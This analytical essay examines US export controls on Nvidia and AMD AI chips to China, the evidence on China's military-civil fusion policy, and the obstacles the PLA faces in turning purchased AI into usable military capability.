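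In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee took the unusual step of publishing the licence data. From December 2025 to May 2026, the department approved exports of about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, roughly a quarter of the 3.4 million companies had requested. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report, lists allocations of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

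All four companies are on the Section 1260H list, so one department licensed powerful chips for companies that another department identifies as military. Some of the approved buyers were added to the list only after they got their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), so the contradiction is slightly smaller than it looks. But the reviews may have been hasty. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control office, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

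At least at first, far fewer chips arrived than Washington had approved. Kessler told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing was also limiting imports. By August it was reportedly issuing its own import licences case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their American-licensed allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

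Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper line, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report. On 17 November the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it had stopped shipping these products. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

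Two days later a new American rule on rented computing took effect. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. That equals about 750 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies.

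The rule applies based on the customer's nationality instead of the chip's location, which addresses the main weakness of a border control. But the threshold applies to a single data centre or a linked group of them, so a Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators. Training a large model that way would be harder.

### What the controls have achieved

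No public evidence shows how much weaker the PLA's AI would be, or would have been, with different controls. The available evidence is indirect, and some of it supports opposite conclusions.

The PLA's requests for American chips suggest that Chinese substitutes were not good enough for some purposes. If so, the controls targeted something the PLA needed. The requests also suggest that the units expected a supplier to be able to deliver the chips. Probasco and colleagues see the requests as a reason not to relax the controls. That seems right, but the requests could equally be a reason to spend more on enforcement.

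Chinese chipmakers have taken over much of the home market, according to James. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argues that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market in which to improve its chips (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*). He is right about the incentive, since a company that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from someone else. But Beijing limited H200 imports while Washington was allowing them, which suggests that it wanted Chinese substitutes anyway. Looser American rules might therefore win back less of the market than Huang expects.

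Stoff and colleagues expected joint papers with defence laboratories to fall after years of official warnings and mandatory training. They found only a modest drop in 2024 and a similar pace in the first half of 2025. Papers can appear years after the work, so some of the effect may still be to come. Even so, the result is a fair measure of how well warnings and disclosure have worked, though not of what a ban would do, because the United States has not tried one.

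### Broad controls or targeted ones

The case for broad controls is strongest for chips. Chips are interchangeable and easy to resell, and a civilian company's models can help the PLA even if the company never deals with it. No list of military suppliers, however complete, would catch that last route. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. (Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, just as Nvidia profits from selling to them.)

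Broad controls are expensive, though. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales in one quarter gives some idea of the revenue at stake. The rules also burden data centres in friendly countries and Chinese companies with no connection to the PLA. Most Chinese companies probably have no such connection, since so few private high-tech firms do defence work.

Kania and Laskai argue for a narrower approach in Defense One (2021). They accept that Chinese companies have several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military, but they say American officials applied the idea of fusion too loosely. The first Trump administration, for instance, tried to ban TikTok partly on the grounds that it was an "active" participant in MCF, but produced little evidence of harm to national security. Targeted controls leave ordinary trade and science alone, and a government can defend each listing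 with evidence about a particular organisation.

They also need far more investigative work. Officials have to read Chinese-language records, follow changes of name and ownership, and visit offices that may be empty. They fall behind again each time a new shell company appears. While the rule on subsidiaries remains suspended, a listed company may not need a shell.

A targeted approach is better suited to research. A defence laboratory can change its English name, but it can't easily replace its staff and equipment, and a few laboratories account for a large share of the joint papers. A ban on federal funding for work with the 45 laboratories would affect 313 known papers over six and a half years, a small part of American science. A ban on work with every Chinese university with some defence connection would affect thousands more, and American scientists would lose access to research they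 also learn from.

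## How well military-civil fusion works

The debate over whether MCF works conflates three questions: how closely China's civilian and defence economies are integrated, whether MCF brought them closer, and whether the PLA's forces can use the AI it buys. The answers can differ. For example, a start-up may sell the PLA drone software for reasons unrelated to Party policy, and the software may then fail at sea. The PLA could also have used American chips, foreign research and downloaded models even if China had never adopted MCF.

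### The case that fusion works

Officials in the first Trump administration held that any technology accessible to China would reach the PLA if it had a military use. Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, applied this reasoning to Google, warning that its work in China could benefit the Chinese military indirectly and even directly, according to Kania and Laskai's CNAS paper.

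In 2021 Emily Weinstein, then an analyst at CSET, argued that comparing military-civil fusion with American cooperation between business and the military is a "false equivalency", because a one-party state has powers over companies that the US government lacks. Google, for example, was able to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. A Chinese company could not count on being allowed to refuse the PLA.

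Even sceptics such as Kania and Laskai think that China's ability to plan for decades, compel compliance and direct investment may give it a structural advantage in the long run. In a study for the Pentagon, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, similarly found that Beijing can align its whole government behind a priority in ways that Washington can't (Weinbaum, O'Connell and colleagues, 2022, *Assessing Systemic Strengths and Vulnerabilities of China's Defense Industrial Base*).

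Counts of contracts also miss informal links. War on the Rocks describes an exercise at a vocational college in Chongqing that featured Unitree machines fitted with rifles and rocket launchers. Students, staff and a military training team developed the exercise.

The best statistics on this side come from McFaul and colleagues' study of AI contracts in 2023 and 2024. Nontraditional vendors won 764 of the 1,254 contracts they bid on, or 61 per cent. Research institutions also won 61 per cent of theirs, and SOEs won 63 per cent. SOEs used to win the overwhelming majority of Chinese military contracts, so near parity in AI would be a large change.

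These win rates have problems, though. The notices name only the three most competitive bids, so a company that always came fourth does not appear in them. The rates also cover only organisations that won at least two contracts. Of the 3,789 bidders in the notices, 2,229 won nothing, and the study did not sort them by ownership. If most were small private companies, which is plausible, the real private success rate is well below 61 per cent. The groups were also often competing for different work, since the average SOE contract was worth more than four times as much.

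The number of bidders may be better evidence than the win rates. Thousands of organisations, most of them small, thought these contracts worth pursuing. McFaul and colleagues explain that a public win can lead to invitation-only contracts, which may be more profitable than civilian sales. Registered suppliers can also get subsidies. Defence work may therefore now be attractive to a small software firm, even if it still isn't to a company the size of Tencent.

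### The sceptical case

In 2021 Kania and Laskai called fusion "primarily aspirational". Official Chinese commentary at the time described the country as only just moving from "initial" to "deep" fusion. Two per cent of private high-tech firms did defence work in 2019, mostly in auxiliary roles.

They attribute the slow progress to Xi leaving most of the underlying conditions alone. He attacked corruption in the military but seems to have largely given up on reforming the big SOEs, whose monopolies discourage private firms from approaching the PLA. Outsiders also could not tell what the MCF investment funds had achieved, and there were reports of "turmoil and greed" in the management of some. *China's Military-Civil Fusion and Military Procurement* (2021) similarly suggests that MCF's record may show how hard it is for China to bring market forces into its state sector.

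Saying that integration is low invites the question of what it is low compared with. In April 2025 Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offered a benchmark that compares China with the United States. It scores both countries on four channels between the civilian and military economies and weights the channels equally. China's score is nearly three times lower than America's. Ding's evidence includes these figures:

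| Measure | China | United States | US figure divided by China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private suppliers | About 22,000 | Nearly 60,000 | 2.7 |
| Competitive bidding | 25% | About 90% | 3.6 |
| Patent citations, spin-on | 2.9 | 9.3 | 3.2 |
| Patent citations, spin-off | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

The patent figures are averages based on Wang's article *Guns and butter* in the Journal of Strategic Studies. Patents cite earlier patents, so citations roughly show where knowledge came from. Wang collected 116,097 active defence-related patents published between 2012 and 2022. The method counts a defence patent's citation of a civilian patent as civilian knowledge entering defence (spin-on), and a later civilian patent's citation of a defence patent as knowledge moving the other way (spin-off). Wang counted only citations between organisations in the same country.

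The largest patent gap is in spin-on, the military's use of civilian technology, which MCF is now mainly meant to improve. Wang concludes that China can generate flows of knowledge but does so inefficiently, and that claims about its "authoritarian advantage" need qualification. Wang expects the United States to keep a lasting lead if current trends persist, especially in its defence sector's ability to draw on civilian technology.

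This partly answers Weinstein. Results can be compared even if the two political systems differ, and if one-party power were very good at joining the civilian and military economies, some of the benefit should appear in bidding, supplier numbers or patents. But a technology that an official obtains by demanding it privately may not appear in any of them.

### How far to trust the benchmark

Several of Ding's Chinese figures date from 2019 or earlier, so they don't cover the AI contracts in CSET's later study or most of what Beijing has done under national strategic integration. Cheung's *Back to the Future* (2025) describes that approach as still in its infancy, so even newer figures might not show much effect yet.

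Definitions are a bigger problem. Ding's figure of 22,000 licensed private suppliers is about 22 times the number of private firms that held China's certificate for weapons research and production in 2016. The two counts almost certainly refer to different kinds of licence, and American suppliers don't need an exact equivalent of either.

Estimates of competition in procurement vary just as much. Ding puts competitive bidding in China at 25 per cent. But in the 2020 PLA procurement records that Fedasiuk and colleagues collected, bidding accounted for 82 per cent of the awards they classed as either competitive or single-source. Both figures could be right, because the PLA has usually bought major weapons from a single SOE without competition, while published notices are mostly for smaller items. A measure that includes the major weapons will be much lower than one based on the notices.

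Part of the patent gap may come from patent law. American applicants must by law disclose relevant earlier work they know about, so American patents tend to have long citation lists. But that would raise the American figures for both spin-on and spin-off, so it doesn't easily explain why the spin-on gap is so much wider. *Guns and butter* calls the measure noisy and presents it as a proof of concept.

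Weighting the channels equally is also a choice, and there's no obvious reason why each should matter equally to a military. China trails on every line of the table, by factors of 1.4 to 3.6, so different weights for these figures would change the "nearly three times" estimate of the American lead, but not which country leads.

The main limitation of these figures is that none is specific to AI. A country can have a low average and still have strong links in a few industries. Kania and Laskai saw early successes in drones, robotics, small satellites and the rockets that launch them. In 2023 Kania told Congress's commission that fusion might have its greatest effect in newer fields, including AI, robotics and cyberspace.

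The companies in McFaul and colleagues' study fit that pattern. Chengdu JOUAV, a drone maker listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, reports customers in 40 countries and won 12 PLA contracts, mostly for drones and related technology. PIESAT, a listed satellite company, sold the PLA a big-data analysis and AI system for $572,622. Software can be even harder for a benchmark to capture, because a military unit can download DeepSeek without needing a licensed supplier, holding a competition or citing a patent.

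### Whether the policy deserves the credit

Private companies could have moved into defence without MCF. McFaul and colleagues found that 73 of the 243 nontraditional vendors were founded between 2015 and 2017, while Xi was promoting the policy. Those were also boom years for Chinese technology companies, and the study does not establish which mattered more. Separating the two would require data on how many private firms were bidding before the PLA opened its procurement website in 2015, but CSET's published collections begin in 2020.

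Judging by the vendors' locations, the PLA generally seems to buy directly from companies near its traditional suppliers, and to get the products of the best-known commercial firms by other means. Of the organisations that won at least two contracts, 97 are in Beijing and another 50 are in Sichuan and Shaanxi, both old centres of the arms industry. Zhejiang has only five, although it is one of China's leading AI centres and the home of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Unitree. Guangdong is an exception, with little history as a defence centre but 20 organisations, 16 of them nontraditional vendors.

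*Modernizing a giant* (Dupont-Sinhsattanak, 2025) gives the policy more credit. It draws on financial data from listed Chinese companies and several case studies, and finds that the policy pushed state-owned firms to become more efficient and concentrate on their main businesses, and encouraged private firms to enter the defense industry gradually. But state-owned firms still get larger subsidies and have better connections to the national research system. Private firms mostly supply parts to the big conglomerates, the only companies that can assemble advanced weapons.

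Listed companies are not typical of the PLA's AI suppliers, however. At least 208 of CSET's 243 nontraditional vendors had less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum that shareholders commit to a company. Sichuan Tengden's sale of a complete combat drone to the Rocket Force is so far a rare exception to the rule about assembly.

Many American technology firms also sell to the large arms makers that build complete systems, so working as a subcontractor isn't necessarily a sign of failure. Subcontracting becomes a problem if the conglomerate has little reason to choose the best supplier, or keeps so much of the profit that good companies stay away. Dupont-Sinhsattanak's findings on subsidies and connections suggest that Chinese SOEs are still partly protected from competition.

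Weinbaum and colleagues found that weak links between the government's science organisations, companies and research institutes kept knowledge from passing between them effectively. They also judged that in some areas the central government lacks a clear view of what its own SOEs are doing. That limits what orders from the top can achieve, as does the leadership's finite attention: "Xi Jinping can do anything, but he cannot do everything." If the whole industry turns towards the leadership's latest priority, other work may suffer, and the priority may prove to be the wrong one. Tighter Party control may also make entrepreneurs more cautious, although MCF depends on them taking risks.

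RAND completed that research in October 2021, and it covers the whole arms industry, including engines and raw materials. The researchers could find no data on the size or quality of China's defence software industry. Their finding of weak links is therefore good evidence about the system that MCF inherited, but little evidence about AI companies in particular.

### From purchase to use

A contract gives the PLA a product, but not the data, training or testing it needs to rely on that product in a war. The evidence on how the PLA moves from buying a product to using it reliably comes largely from what Chinese specialists write for one another.

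*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a CSET study, examined 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, 59 of which discussed obstacles. Their authors included 20 from the PLA or its academies and 16 from the defence industry. Many worried that China was behind the United States. They pointed to poor collection and management of military data, a lack of high-end sensors, weak technical standards and insufficient testing. They also doubted that military networks would stay secure and connected in an intense war, or that AI systems were trustworthy enough to use in one.

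A private company can help with some of this, for instance by selling a better sensor. But it can't supply records of battles the PLA has never fought or make different parts of the military adopt common standards. Opening procurement to more bidders does little to solve those problems.

The articles are only indirect evidence of the PLA's weaknesses. Some authors had no access to secret programmes, and open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. Bresnick therefore counted a recommendation to develop something as a sign that China lacked it, which may sometimes overstate the problem. The American military also faces several of the same obstacles, so the list doesn't show that China is doing worse.

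In a later RAND report, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (March 2026) reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. The PLA was mainly interested in using AI to speed up its "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Gaps in data were still a concern, especially for underwater operations and complex air combat. Researchers proposed using simulated data and algorithms that can learn from fewer examples.

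The PLA has also long complained of "five incapables" among its officers, including difficulty judging a situation or handling surprises. AI might help such officers, but they also have to know when its advice is wrong. Some PLA writers feared that commanders would stop looking at information the system hadn't selected. One proposal was to send personnel to work on large national construction projects that use AI and then bring them back to the PLA, which would be a form of fusion through people instead of products.

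Wang and colleagues found reports from several regions of PLA units using AI to manage logistics information, and many accounts of its use in education and simulated training. They found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up combat decisions or coordinate groups of machines. The most visible uses were the ones closest to civilian business. The researchers expect more such uses, since Chinese factories already use AI to manage stock and the country has large markets for drones and self-driving vehicles.

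The absence of public combat applications is weak evidence that none exist, because the PLA would have good reason to hide them and the researchers could read only the abstracts or summaries of some articles. Good news from the official press also calls for caution. The PLA displayed unmanned systems at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, which shows that it had the equipment but not how well the equipment would work against an enemy jamming its signals.

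The PLA may turn purchases into capabilities fastest in cyber operations. Hacking tools work on ordinary software and networks, so a unit can practise on a closed range without sonar recordings or experience of air combat. The PLA requested DeepSeek for such a range in July 2026, a year after the period that RAND reviewed, and commercial models have become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws since the articles in CSET's study appeared. The obstacles that Chinese experts described in 2022 probably still apply to underwater drone swarms, but much less to hacking.
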